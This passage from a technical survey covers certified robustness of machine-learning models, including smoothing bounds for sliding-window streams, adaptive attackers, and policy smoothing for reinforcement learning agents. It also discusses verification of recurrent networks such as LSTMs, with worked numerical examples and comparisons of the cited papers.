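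### The cost of a longer window

For small changes, ψ(ε) is about 0.4ε/σ, so the theorem bounds the fall in performance at roughly 0.4wε/σ. Doubling the window doubles the bound unless the defender also doubles the noise. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.16 for a window of two items and 0.80 for a window of ten. For windows of 13 or more items, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

For Gaussian noise, a tighter limit is available by a calculation that does not appear in the paper of Kumar and colleagues. It treats the whole window as a single vector, as ordinary smoothing does. The ℓ2 change to this vector is at most the sum of the changes to its items, so the expected score for the window falls by at most ψ of that sum. Each item counts towards at most w windows, which means that the sums average at most wε. Jensen's inequality then gives

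|Z − Z_ε| ≤ ψ(wε).

This is never larger than wψ(ε), because ψ is concave and starts at zero. For ten items in the example, it is 0.68 instead of 0.80. The calculation holds for both kinds of attacker and, like the original proof, assumes that the attacker fixes the changes before the defender draws the noise. Applying the 2022 theorem to one window drawn at random from the stream gives the same result, because a single draw does not require the windows to be independent.

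Kumar and colleagues state that they have not proved their bound tight. The calculation shows that it is not tight for Gaussian noise, except for windows of one item. But ψ(wε) cannot be improved without further information about the model. An attacker who adds a spike of size wε to every w-th item stays within the average limit of ε and places a spike in every window. In the worst case, the model's score depends on a flat boundary halfway between the clean and altered windows, and its expected value falls by exactly ψ(wε). With windows of ten items, accuracy would drop from 84% to 16%.

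The attacker needs this freedom to concentrate changes. If no item can change by more than ε, a window can change by at most √w·ε, and the limit becomes ψ(√w·ε). The table compares the three limits for σ = 1 and ε = 0.2.

| Window size w | Published limit, wψ(ε) | Window as one vector, ψ(wε) | No item changes by more than 0.2, ψ(√w·ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
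| 10 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 20 | Vacuous | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Knowing the physical range of a sensor can therefore help a defender far more than using the better proof. The item-by-item proof is more general, since it needs only a distance and a noise distribution for single items. For some kinds of noise, its limit is also just as good. For example, with uniform noise on an interval of width b and changes measured by the sum of absolute differences, ψ(d) = d/b and the first two limits are equal.

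Kumar and colleagues conclude that models with smaller windows are provably more robust. Their performance does fall less, but the guaranteed accuracy is Z minus the fall, and Z may be lower for a model with a smaller window. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time with a window of one item and 95% with a window of two. At σ = 1 and ε = 0.2, its guaranteed accuracy is 62% with one item and 79% with two.

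### Comparison with the Cohen certificate

With w = 1, the theorem applies to separate inputs and can be compared with the certificate of Cohen and colleagues. If a model is right on a share p of the noisy copies of an input, their argument limits the fall in that share to

p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

for an attacker who can change the input by at most ε. As noted earlier, this is at least as tight as the total variation limit ψ(ε). Kumar and colleagues plot both limits and describe their own as almost on a par for most meaningful guarantees.

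That description fits large changes better than small ones. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, a change of 2.0 could lower p by up to 0.66 according to the Cohen formula and 0.68 according to the theorem. For a change of 0.2, the figures are 0.04 and 0.08. If the model is right on 99% of noisy copies, the same change of 0.2 could lower p by up to 0.007 according to the Cohen formula, but the theorem's bound is still 0.08, about twelve times as much.

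Much of this gap arises because the theorem covers a stronger attacker. If only the average change is limited to 0.2, the attacker can leave 94% of the inputs unchanged and change each of the others by 3.3. Against the worst-case model with p = 0.99 on every input, this lowers average accuracy by 0.05, more than seven times the drop from changing every input by 0.2. The theorem's limit of 0.08 is therefore reasonably close to what such an attacker could achieve. A certificate that assumes a fixed limit of 0.2 per input would not cover this attack.

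### Tests on speech and movement

Kumar and colleagues tested the certificate on two tasks with M5, a convolutional network designed for raw sound waves. For the first task, they joined one-second recordings of the spoken digits zero to nine into longer streams, with background noise such as running tap water behind and between the words. The network classified each window as one of the ten digits or as noise. In the second task, it classified six channels of accelerometer and gyroscope data, recorded 50 times a second, into six activities such as standing, lying down and walking upstairs. The main tests used windows of two items, and the correct answer was the class that filled most of the window.

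The networks were trained on inputs with added Gaussian noise. For speech, with sound values between 0 and 1, the noise's standard deviation σ ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. For movement, σ ranged from 4 to 10, although the signals had a standard deviation of only 1. A network can sometimes find a pattern under so much noise because each movement window contains 3,000 values, and the errors in separate values partly cancel.

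The guarantees cover changes that are small per value. With σ = 10, an average change of 5 per movement item lowers accuracy by at most 0.39. This change shifts each of an item's 1,500 values by 0.13 standard deviations if it is spread evenly. For speech with σ = 0.8, an average change of 0.2 lowers accuracy by at most 0.20 and, if spread evenly, shifts each sound value by about 0.3% of its range.

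Kumar and colleagues built a greedy attack to see how a real one would compare with these limits. By step j, the attacker's changes may total up to jε. The algorithm divides the unused budget into 15 equal parts and looks for the smallest number of parts that is enough to cause an error. To test each amount, it alters only the newest item, using projected gradient descent, a gradient-based search that keeps the change within a set size. If it finds an error, it makes the change. Otherwise it leaves the item alone and saves the budget. For the second kind of attacker, a similar search alters the whole window.

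Kumar and colleagues' graphs show that the accuracy of the noise-trained models under attack stayed above the certified limit on both tasks. On the movement data, the attacker who could alter every window afresh did much more damage than the one who could change each item only once, and brought accuracy closer to the limit. The worst-case limit is the same for both attackers, so the difference reflects how much easier it is to find an effective change when it need not carry over to the next window. Smaller windows also gave better guarantees on both tasks when the best noise level was chosen for each size, so in these tests any loss of clean accuracy did not outweigh the smaller drop in accuracy that an attack could cause.

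Kumar and colleagues write that the graphs validate the certificates. An attack that pushed accuracy below the bound would have exposed an error in the proof or the code, but failure to do so is weak evidence that the bound is close to the true worst case. The greedy algorithm uses its budget at the first opportunity, even if causing a later error would use less of it. It also ignores how changing the newest item affects the next window. The gap between accuracy under attack and the bound could therefore come from either a weak attack or a loose bound.

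### Windows of two long items

The window size w is only two because each item groups many readings. A speech item contains 4,000 sound values, or a quarter of a second of audio, and a movement item covers five seconds. The windows therefore last half a second for speech and ten seconds for movement, which are reasonable lengths for these tasks.

Grouping sound values into larger items improves the guarantee because changes within an item combine as a Euclidean norm, while changes to different items add up. Suppose an attacker shifts every sound value by about 0.003, which changes each item of 4,000 values by 0.2. With σ = 1, the theorem limits the fall to 0.16. If each sound value counts as an item instead, the average change is 0.003 and the window has 8,000 items. The limit for the same attack is then about 10, which is too large to guarantee anything.

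Using longer items restricts the model to one prediction per item, so the speech network makes only four predictions a second. A detector that moves its window forward by one sound value at a time would put each value into 8,000 windows, and the grouping would no longer apply. The defender could instead state the budget as the average ℓ2 change to a window, η. By the 2022 theorem, the fall is then at most ψ(η), a bound that does not include w. But the difficulty is then in choosing η, because a spike in one item counts towards every window that contains it.

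### Failures at critical moments

The threat model of Kumar and colleagues covers an attacker who waits for a decisive moment, such as a car's approach to a stop sign, but the guarantee may not protect the decision made at that moment. For example, a model might make 10,000 predictions, 100 of which lead to a trade, with w = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.2. Average accuracy can fall by at most 0.16, but this allows an expected 1,600 additional errors, which could include all 100 trades. The attacker's total budget is 2,000, enough to use 20 on each trade, which is twenty times the standard deviation of the noise.

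The argument for ψ(wε) also applies to a chosen share s of the predictions. The attacker may put the whole budget into the windows of those predictions, so the average fall among them is at most ψ(wε/s). With the same values, this limit is 0.31 when s is 1/2, 0.95 when s is 1/10, and practically 1 when s is 1/100. Protecting rare events therefore requires a separate limit on the changes near them.

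*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of such an attack, on a convolutional network for the Large Hadron Collider. The network helps operators at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, align crystals that steer stray particles away from the beam. As a crystal rotates, the network reads a sliding window of two radiation signals and indicates when the crystal has reached the right angle. An altered reading must have the same value in every window that contains it, as with the first attacker of Kumar and colleagues.

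Fink and colleagues optimised one small change to the signals across 16 successive windows around the correct alignment. The network then classified the region as a weaker, unwanted effect of the crystal, while the rest of the scan looked the same. An operator who relied on the network could miss the best angle and have to repeat the scan. In a scan of 1,000 windows, 16 errors would reduce average accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but those are the windows operators run the scan to find. The experiment was a proof of concept on a single recording, so it shows that a run of errors is possible but not how often one would occur.

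Unequal classes cause a similar problem in the speech task. If background noise filled 80% of a stream, a network that missed every spoken digit could still be 80% accurate, so a certified accuracy of 75% would not rule out a useless keyword detector. The defender could compute a separate average for windows that contain speech, but by the calculation above, with s = 0.2, the attacker would have five times as much budget for each of those windows.

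### Later use of the theorem

No later work appears to have tightened the theorem or extended it to other streaming models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) cites the paper. Aounon Kumar's doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, includes the result alongside certificates for shifts in the input distribution, reinforcement learning and structured outputs such as images. The dissertation aims to move beyond independent inputs and a fixed budget for each.

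The theorem could be useful for the network in the collider study. Fink and colleagues relied on attacks because their network rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation, which formal verification tools handle poorly. Smoothing allows this rescaling because the score f_i can be any function of the noisy window, as long as the defender adds the noise to the raw signal first. The network would have to remain accurate on noisy signals, and operators would still need a separate guarantee for the few windows around the correct angle.

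## Attackers who react to earlier outputs

The proof of the sliding-window theorem assumes that the attacker chooses every change before the defender draws any noise. On a live stream, an attacker can watch the model's outputs first. If a trading model sells at a price that should have made it buy, the noise probably distorted the model's reading of that price, and the attacker can use this when altering the next price. An attacker who chooses each change after seeing earlier inputs, noise or outputs is called adaptive.

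Much of the work on adaptive attackers concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An episode is one run of the task, such as a single game. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and collects a reward. The action can affect every later observation.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the total reward of an episode. The agent adds Gaussian noise once to each observation and acts on the result. The attacker can alter every observation and divide a total budget B freely between steps. The ℓ2 norm of the changes from all steps, joined into one vector, may not exceed B.

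### Why the standard proof fails

The proof by Cohen and colleagues compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one shifted from the other. Kumar and colleagues use a two-step episode to show why this comparison fails. At the first step, the noisy versions of the clean and altered observations form two overlapping Gaussians, as before. The agent then acts on the noisy observation, and its action may reveal something about the noise. Since the attacker's second change can depend on the first step's noise, the two noisy observations together no longer follow a shifted Gaussian.

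Suppose σ = 1 and the attacker leaves the first observation alone. The attacker then raises the second observation by 1 if the noise on the first is positive, and lowers it by 1 otherwise. On a graph with the first noise on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the right half of the clean cloud of samples moves up and the left half moves down, which no single shift of the whole cloud could do.

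The worst-case boundary changes too. In the worst case, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time without an attack succeeds only below 1.28 in the right half and above −1.28 in the left half. In each half, the attack moves the cloud a distance of 1 towards the boundary, so the chance of success falls to Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 0.61. A fixed shift of 1 would reduce it to the same value, and the general proof explains why.

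### A proof for adaptive attackers

The proof first removes any randomness from the attacker's own choices. The expected damage from a random choice is an average over the possible options, so an attacker who always takes the most damaging option does at least as much damage without randomness.

The proof can then assume that every attack uses exactly the full budget B, because enlarging the last change to use up any unspent budget can only lower the worst-case chance of success.

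The main step works backwards from the end of the episode. Everything that happened before step j determines the remaining budget. Because the noise has the same spread in every direction, the worst-case probability depends only on the combined length of the remaining changes. The attacker could therefore replace the changes at steps j and j + 1 with one change of the same length at step j. Repeating this moves the whole budget into a single coordinate of the first observation. Kumar and colleagues call the result an adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma.

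What remains is the one-dimensional problem that Cohen and colleagues solved. If an episode has a certain outcome with probability at least p without an attack, then under any allowed attack the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The outcome can be any yes-or-no event, such as a total reward above 100. The formula is the same as for a fixed attack of size B, so covering adaptive attackers does not weaken the guarantee. A real attacker may still gain a lot by adapting, because most agents are far from the worst case.

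The bound is tight for a simple game in which the agent makes one decision and earns the reward only if the first coordinate of the noisy observation is below a threshold. An attacker who uses the full budget B to raise that coordinate lowers the chance of success exactly to the bound. A better guarantee therefore requires information about the game. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the game, since each observation may depend in any way on the whole history, including the agent's own actions.

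To certify the average reward, the defender runs many noisy episodes and estimates the probability that the reward exceeds each possible value. The formula lowers each of these probabilities, and the sum of the lowered probabilities is a lower bound on the average reward. In Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point per step, the average reward is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each step.

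*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) addresses the opposite case, in which the defender adapts and the attacker's change is fixed. The defence reads an input several times with fresh noise, and each reading can depend on the results of earlier ones. For noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, the certified radius is the same as for one reading with σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²). For example, two readings with noise of 0.71 give the same radius as one with noise of 0.5. The proof uses a rule from differential privacy for combining Gaussian noise over several steps. It also gives the policy-smoothing bound when applied to an attacker with a fixed limit at each step.

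### Certifying actions or whole episodes

Earlier certificates for agents were step-wise, showing that an attack within a fixed limit cannot change the action at a given step. If this holds at every step, the total reward cannot change. But a single uncertified action can leave the total reward without a useful guarantee, even if that action hardly matters. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's position matters little while the ball is moving away. A whole-episode certificate allows such actions to change.

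Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) developed certificates of both kinds in *CROP* for agents that estimate each action's future reward, called its Q-value, and choose the action with the highest value. Their attacker can change every observation by up to ε, with no further limit over the episode.

To certify single actions, they average the Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation, rescale the averages to between 0 and 1, and use the two highest in the Cohen formula in place of class probabilities. The radii can be small because one action often makes little difference to the future reward. If the rescaled values are 0.62 and 0.58, the radius is only about 0.05σ. The calculation took two to nine seconds per step, too slow for most live systems. Unlike an image classifier, the agent cannot abstain, so it takes the best action whether or not the certificate succeeds.

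For whole episodes of H steps, one of their methods bounds a percentile of the total reward. The p-th percentile under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

With 500 steps and ε = 0.1σ, the agent's median reward under attack is at least the reward it exceeds in about 98.7% of clean episodes. At ε = 0.16σ, 10,000 episodes are too few to certify any median at 95% confidence.

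Wu and colleagues state that this method cannot be used against an adaptive attacker, because their proof treats the sequence of changes as fixed. The adaptive lemma removes that restriction. If the change at each step is at most ε, the total change over H steps is at most ε√H. Setting B = ε√H in the policy-smoothing theorem then gives the same percentile formula.

Their other whole-episode method uses the certified radii to find which actions an attacker could cause at each state, then searches every resulting course of the game for the lowest total reward. This gives a worst-case guarantee instead of a statistical one, and in many tests that minimum equalled the reward under an actual attack. But the method requires a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Searches over 200 steps of an Atari video game took from a few hours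 to five days, and searches for Cartpole and a driving simulator covered only ten steps.

Another weakness of the search is that confidence in its result falls as the number of states an attacker could exploit grows. Each radius has a failure probability of 0.05, and Wu and colleagues multiply the confidence levels over all these states. With 14 states, confidence in the whole result is already below one half. The Bonferroni correction would solve this.

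### Experiments on four games

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks and ran 10,000 noisy episodes to certify each agent at 95% confidence. The tasks were Cartpole, Mountain Car and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. They used a one-round version of Pong that ends at the first point, usually after about 100 steps. Freeway episodes lasted 250 steps. In Mountain Car, the agent has 999 steps to drive a weak car out of a valley. Its actions vary continuously, so certifying that an action stays exactly the same would make little sense.

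The agents read several recent frames at a time, and the attacker could alter each frame only once, when it first appeared. The altered frame then stayed in the agent's memory. The attack used its budget adaptively, altering an observation only if doing so could cause an action with a much lower Q-value, and saving the remaining budget for later.

In one-round Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward was higher than the reward ordinary agents earned under attack. Kumar and colleagues do not report this for Freeway or Mountain Car. An ordinary Cartpole agent that read five frames was much more vulnerable to attack than one that read only the latest frame, perhaps because it had 20 input values instead of four.

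The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but this may only mean that the attack was weak. The attack chose each change by averaging over 128 draws of noise, while the agent acted on a single draw that the attack could not predict. At the reported speeds, 10,000 episodes take about half an hour for Cartpole and nearly four hours for Freeway. The defender runs these episodes once per agent, and the agent then acts at almost its normal speed.

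### Why long episodes are difficult

The certificates were much less useful for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, because the guaranteed score no longer exceeded what an ordinary agent scored under attack. Kumar and colleagues explain that their worst case allows one early change to affect every later reward, whereas in Pong little carries over between rounds. An attacker therefore needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds to do the same average damage, but the agent's tolerance for noise does not grow with that budget.

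Suppose, for example, that σ = 1, the total budget is 1, and the agent plays 25 rounds, winning each with probability 0.9. If the rounds were completely separate and the attacker had to fix the budget for each one before it began, the average change per round could be at most 1/√25 = 0.2. The average chance of winning would then fall by at most 0.08. The whole-episode formula, which does not assume separate rounds, allows the chance of any outcome with p = 0.9 to fall by up to 0.29.

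The next table compares policy smoothing with the sliding-window theorem when σ = 1, the attacker can change each observation by at most 0.1, and an episode succeeds with probability 0.9 without an attack.

| Steps | Total change B | Guaranteed chance of success | Largest fall in average accuracy, two-item window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
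| 10,000 | 10 | Almost 0 | 0.08 |

If the limit of 0.1 applied only on average, policy smoothing would do even worse. The attacker could put the changes for all 100 steps into one observation, raising B from 1 to 10. The window theorem already covers this case.

The last two columns measure different things, and the decline in the guaranteed chance of success is partly due to keeping p at 0.9. Average accuracy becomes very predictable over a long stream that does not react to the model. Suppose a model with a two-item window makes 10,000 predictions with fresh noise, each with a 90% chance of being right. Without an attack, the chance that its accuracy falls below 81% is less than e⁻¹⁶² by Hoeffding's inequality, so Φ⁻¹(p) is about 17.8. Changing both items in every window by 0.1 gives B = 14.1. Policy smoothing still guarantees at least 81% accuracy with a probability above 99.9%.

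Sampling cannot establish such an extreme p. Even if all 10,000 test episodes succeed, the 95% lower confidence limit on p is 0.9997, and a total change of 3.4σ reduces the guarantee to one half. At 0.1σ per step, the attacker can reach that total in about 1,200 steps. If one early mistake can decide the whole episode, p may not approach one even as episodes get longer. In their sliding-window paper, Kumar and colleagues infer from the tightness result that guarantees independent of length may be difficult to obtain when predictions depend on the entire stream. This inference is correct for arbitrary environments, but it does not apply to every long stream.

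### Later certificates for agents

Recent work has mostly kept the policy-smoothing bound and tried to get better results from it. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, observe that the certified reward falls rapidly to zero as the budget grows, and change how the agent learns. Ordinary training for smoothing only adds noise to the observations. Their method also favours policies with larger certified radii at individual steps, because small errors at each step accumulate over the episode. This extra goal can distort the agent's Q-values, so a second network learns them in the usual way and the agent imitates that network's choices. The method achieved up to twice the certified average reward of earlier training methods.

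*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies a measure that penalises variable rewards as well as low ones, because an average can hide occasional disasters. It assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, and cites policy smoothing for this. In policy smoothing, the attacker can also change later observations, and changing only the first is derived as the worst case. The lemma justifies the assumption for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits used in the paper's experiments, since an ℓ1 limit also limits the ℓ2 norm. But the paper's method also allows higher norms, for which an attacker can achieve a larger total ℓ2 change by spreading the budget over many steps. The assumption would then exclude some of the strongest attacks.

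Li and colleagues found that moderately cautious training usually raised the certified reward, even when the certificate measured only the average. In a maintenance task, a cautious agent repaired a machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the machine's condition was less likely to change its decision. Too much caution caused unnecessary repairs and lowered the certified reward.

Noise can also make a certified agent perform too poorly to use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies agents that must find routes without colliding. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced their success rate to about 65% when there was no attack, so the developers deployed the agents without smoothing, and therefore without a guarantee. They report the certificates only as a check on how smoothly the policy responds to its inputs.

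### The window bound against an adaptive attacker

Kumar and colleagues' sliding-window theorem treats the altered items as fixed. Its proof extends to adaptive attackers if the stream does not react to the model, as with sound from a microphone, but the steps must be reordered.

Take a window of three items, a, b and c, in order of arrival. The original proof passes through the window (a, b, c′), in which only the newest item is altered. An adaptive attacker may have chosen c′ after learning about the noise on a′ and b′, so this mixed window has no clear meaning. The proof should instead start from the attacked window and restore the newest item first:

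(a′, b′, c′) → (a′, b′, c) → (a′, b, c) → (a, b, c).

With everything that happened before c arrived held fixed, the attacker has chosen c′, but the defender has not yet drawn the noise for it. Replacing c′ with c therefore changes the expected score by at most ψ(d_c), as before. With c restored, no later choice by the attacker depends on the noise on b′, so the same argument lets us replace b′ with b, and then a′ with a.

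The sizes of the changes are now random because they depend on earlier noise. But in every run they average at most ε, so adding up the limits and applying Jensen's inequality gives wψ(ε) again. The 0.08 drop in the table therefore also holds against an adaptive attacker.

This argument requires the attacker to choose each change before the defender draws the noise for it. If the defender reuses noise, an attacker who can alter an item separately in every window could violate this requirement. Suppose the attacker has worked out that the noise on an item is +0.7 and that the model changes its answer at 1.0. In the next window, raising a clean value of zero by just over 0.3 is certain to change the answer. Drawing fresh noise for every window prevents this. If the attacker can change each item only once, on arrival, the defender can safely reuse the noise.

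The tighter limits from the previous section also apply to these attackers in two cases. If every window gets fresh noise, the attack on each window is a fixed shift once the past is known, so the limit ψ(wε) still holds. If no item can change by more than ε, the adaptive lemma gives the limit ψ(√w·ε) for each window, even when windows reuse noise.

Fresh noise also limits how far the results of a single run are likely to fall below expectation by chance. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales gives the same margin for chance as for independent predictions.

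### When outputs change later inputs

The argument fails if later inputs depend on the model's earlier outputs. The proof requires c to stay the same when b replaces b′. But if the model's output after reading b′ influences what arrives next, restoring b also changes c and possibly everything after it. A window limits how many past items the model reads at once, but an old item can still affect the model through later items that it helped to produce.

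An extreme example shows how far off the bound can be. A system's first answer decides which of two streams follows: an easy one, on which it is always right, if the answer is correct, or one on which it is always wrong if not. With σ = 1 and a 90% chance that the first answer is correct, average accuracy is about 90%. In the worst case, a change of 2.56 to the first item reduces that chance to 10%, and average accuracy falls by 80 percentage points. Averaged over 10,000 items, the change is only 0.000256, so for a two-item window the theorem would limit the fall to 0.02 percentage points.

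Policy smoothing gives the correct value here, Φ(1.28 − 2.56) = 0.1. Its total budget doesn't account for effects that fade, so the method can be very pessimistic for Pong and still be valid for this system.

Applications differ in how much a model's outputs affect its later inputs. A trading model that reads only market prices and places small orders has almost no influence on its later inputs. If its orders are large enough to move the price, or if it also reads its own holdings, an early error can affect many later decisions. A recommender system usually has a strong influence on its later inputs, because users can click only on what they see. A false entry in a customer's history may lead to a recommendation that the customer clicks on. That click is a genuine part of the history and can remain in the window after the false entry has left it.

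If the effects of a change end after a known time, a weaker guarantee is possible. When a service divides its stream into sessions of at most m predictions and carries nothing over between them, a change can affect at most m predictions. The same newest-first argument then limits the average fall to mψ(ε). For sessions of 50 predictions and σ = 1, the bound is 0.20 when changes average 0.01 per item, but it is vacuous when they average 0.1.

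With fresh noise for every window, one form of the original bound holds under any amount of feedback. The model's accuracy under attack differs by at most wψ(ε) from the accuracy it would have had on the unaltered versions of the same items, because each comparison begins after the past is fixed. However, the attack may have led the system into a more difficult stream, so accuracy measured before the attack may be a poor estimate of accuracy on those unaltered items. In the extreme example, the system is wrong on the second stream with or without further changes, so the guarantee holds but offers no protection. Similarly, a recommender could predict clicks as accurately as certified after an attack has changed what its customers see and click on.

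## Recurrent networks and unlimited memory

When a system's outputs influence its later inputs, an error can outlast the item that caused it. In a recurrent network, this happens inside the model. The network predicts from a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step using the new item and the previous state, so the first item of a stream can still affect the ten-thousandth prediction. Because no fixed window size w limits an old item's influence, the sliding-window bound, which grows with w, becomes vacuous on a long stream.

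### How an error fades or grows

In the simplest recurrent model, the state is a single number:

h_t = a·h_{t−1} + x_t.

If an attacker raises one input by δ, the state is δ higher at that step and a^k·δ higher after k more steps. After ten more steps, the difference is 0.35δ if a = 0.9 and 2.59δ if a = 1.1.

An attacker who can change every input by up to ε can add a new error at each step while earlier errors shrink or grow. If each step multiplies earlier errors by a = 0.9, the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − 0.9) = 10ε, however long the stream is. If a = 1.1, the total can pass 10ε at the eighth input and reach about 138,000ε after 100 inputs.

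In practice, a hidden state holds many numbers, and a matrix A replaces the number a. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) studies a linear classifier of this kind. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values across any row of A. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the error in the state stays below a fixed limit proportional to 1/(1 − ‖A‖), as in the one-number case. Penalizing values of ‖A‖ above 1 during training raised the certified share of a set of toxic comments from 41% to 59%.

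The condition ‖A‖ < 1 is sufficient for certification but not necessary, although Thapliyal calls it the exact threshold. Suppose the state has two numbers, and at each step the first becomes the second plus half of itself, while the second halves. The first row of A sums to 1.5, so its infinity norm is above 1, yet an error of 1 in the second number leaves an error of only 0.02 in the first after ten steps. Interval bounds for this system also stay finite.

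### Enclosing the hidden state

Practical recurrent networks are not linear. The most common type, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, has a second internal list, the cell state c, and controls it with gates:

c_t = σ(f_t)·c_{t−1} + σ(i_t)·tanh(g_t)

h_t = σ(o_t)·tanh(c_t)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantities f, i, g and o are weighted sums of the new item and the previous hidden state. The forget gate σ(f) sets how much of the old cell state is kept, so it has the same role as a, but its value changes with the input.

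Interval bound propagation works here as it does for image classifiers, except that the verifier repeats it at every time step. The ranges computed for the hidden state after one item form an enclosure, and the verifier uses this enclosure and the range of the next item as inputs to the next step.

The products make the enclosure too large. Suppose a forget gate lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the old cell state lies between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds their product between 0.5 and 1.8. But if the gate falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.5 as the cell state rises from 1 to 2, the true product stays between 0.9 and about 1.06. The excess width then enters all four weighted sums at the next step.

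Linear bounds preserve some of these relations. The verifier encloses each curved function between two straight lines, or each product of two variables between two planes, and expresses the final scores as linear functions of the inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. But the bounds get looser as ranges widen. For example, suppose tanh is enclosed between two parallel lines with the same slope as the line joining its end points. The lines are 0.16 apart for inputs between −1 and 1, and 0.57 apart for inputs between −2 and 2. Loose bounds at one step therefore loosen the bounds at the next.

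### From POPQORN to Prover

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) developed linear bounds for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have fewer gates than LSTMs. Their method uses gradient descent to find the planes that bound each product, carries the linear bounds back from the output to the first item, and searches for the largest ε at which the correct class still has the highest score.

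In their main tests, they cut images of handwritten digits into slices, called frames, and let the attacker change every pixel in every frame by up to ε. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units and four frames, the average certified ε was 0.020, while the attack they used for comparison needed 0.25. With 14 frames, the certified ε fell to 0.010 and the attack needed 0.31. The smallest successful change lies between the certified ε and the attack's ε, which differed by a factor of 13 with four frames and 32 with 14. Certifying 1,000 images on a server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours with four frames and a day with 14.

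Most of that time goes into finding planes. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster verifier, Prover. Prover samples 100 points on the curved surface and uses linear programming to fit the closest plane that lies below all of them. The surface may still dip below the plane between the samples, so Prover calculates the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount. It finds the upper plane in the same way.

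The closest plane for each product is not always the best choice for the whole network. Prover's slower version therefore fits five candidate planes for each bound and learns how to mix them. Any weighted average of valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the optimiser can choose the weights that most improve the final margin between classes. In a small example with one LSTM cell, the closest planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the margin between the correct and wrong scores, which could not certify the prediction because it was negative. The learned mixture raised the bound to 0.01 and certified the prediction.

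When every frame could be perturbed, with ε = 0.01, the slower version certified 91% of correctly classified digits for four frames and 63% for seven. Adding layers did not cause a similar drop for the slower version. With four frames, it certified 95% for a three-layer network, while the faster version's rate fell from 89% with one layer to 65% with three.

Ryou and colleagues also certified speech classifiers, including the steps that turn raw sound into frequency bands. On spoken digits, the faster version certified 86% of recordings against changes at −90 decibels relative to the loudest point. A change of that size is about one part in 32,000 of the peak, roughly the smallest step in a 16-bit recording at full volume. Replacing the linear bounds for squares and logarithms in the sound processing with plain intervals reduced the certified share to 61%. On a harder task with 35 words,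 the slower version certified 75% at −110 decibels, a tenth the size of a −90 decibel change, and 46% at −100.

### Why early frames have smaller bounds

Ryou and colleagues also measured how much a single frame could change if the other six stayed fixed. All three methods they compared, POPQORN and two versions of Prover, certified smaller bounds for early frames than for later ones. The first frame is the hardest to certify because its range must pass through every later step. Certifying it took an average of 65 seconds per image with the faster version of Prover, 348 with the slower version and 2,160 with POPQORN.

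There are two possible reasons for the smaller bounds. Ryou and colleagues attributed them to the verifier, because the looseness from frame 1 accumulates over six more steps. Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern in digits recorded as pen movements but attributed it to the data, because moving an early point displaces the rest of the stroke.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, trained LSTMs and GRUs on film reviews. To separate the network's own behaviour from the looseness of the enclosure, they measured how fast a small error grows in the network and in interval arithmetic. For a typical review, errors faded in the network, as in the recurrence with a = 0.9, but the interval calculation multiplied them by about 1.2 to 2.3 per word, as in the recurrence with a = 1.1 or worse.

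The same can happen without gates if the state rotates. An upright square turned by 45 degrees fits only inside a larger upright square, and this enlargement repeats at every step. The table shows what happens to an error of size 1.

| Recurrence | True error after ten steps | Error in the interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One number, a = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Two numbers, turned by 45° and shrunk by 15% per step | 0.19 | 6.2 |
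| Trained LSTM or GRU, at the average rate for a typical review | Fades | 5 to 4,400 |

In these LSTMs and GRUs, intervals certified no review against a change to a word 128 or more places before the end. POPQORN and Prover use linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals, so their results should deteriorate more slowly with distance. Xie and Alanwar tested a related linear method at a distance of 64 words, where intervals certified nothing. On each of the 20 reviews tested per network, the certified radius was at least a tenth of the radius for the last word, but each bound took nearly three minutes to compute. Much of the apparent fragility of gated networks to changes in early items therefore likely comes from the verifier.

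### One altered frame or many

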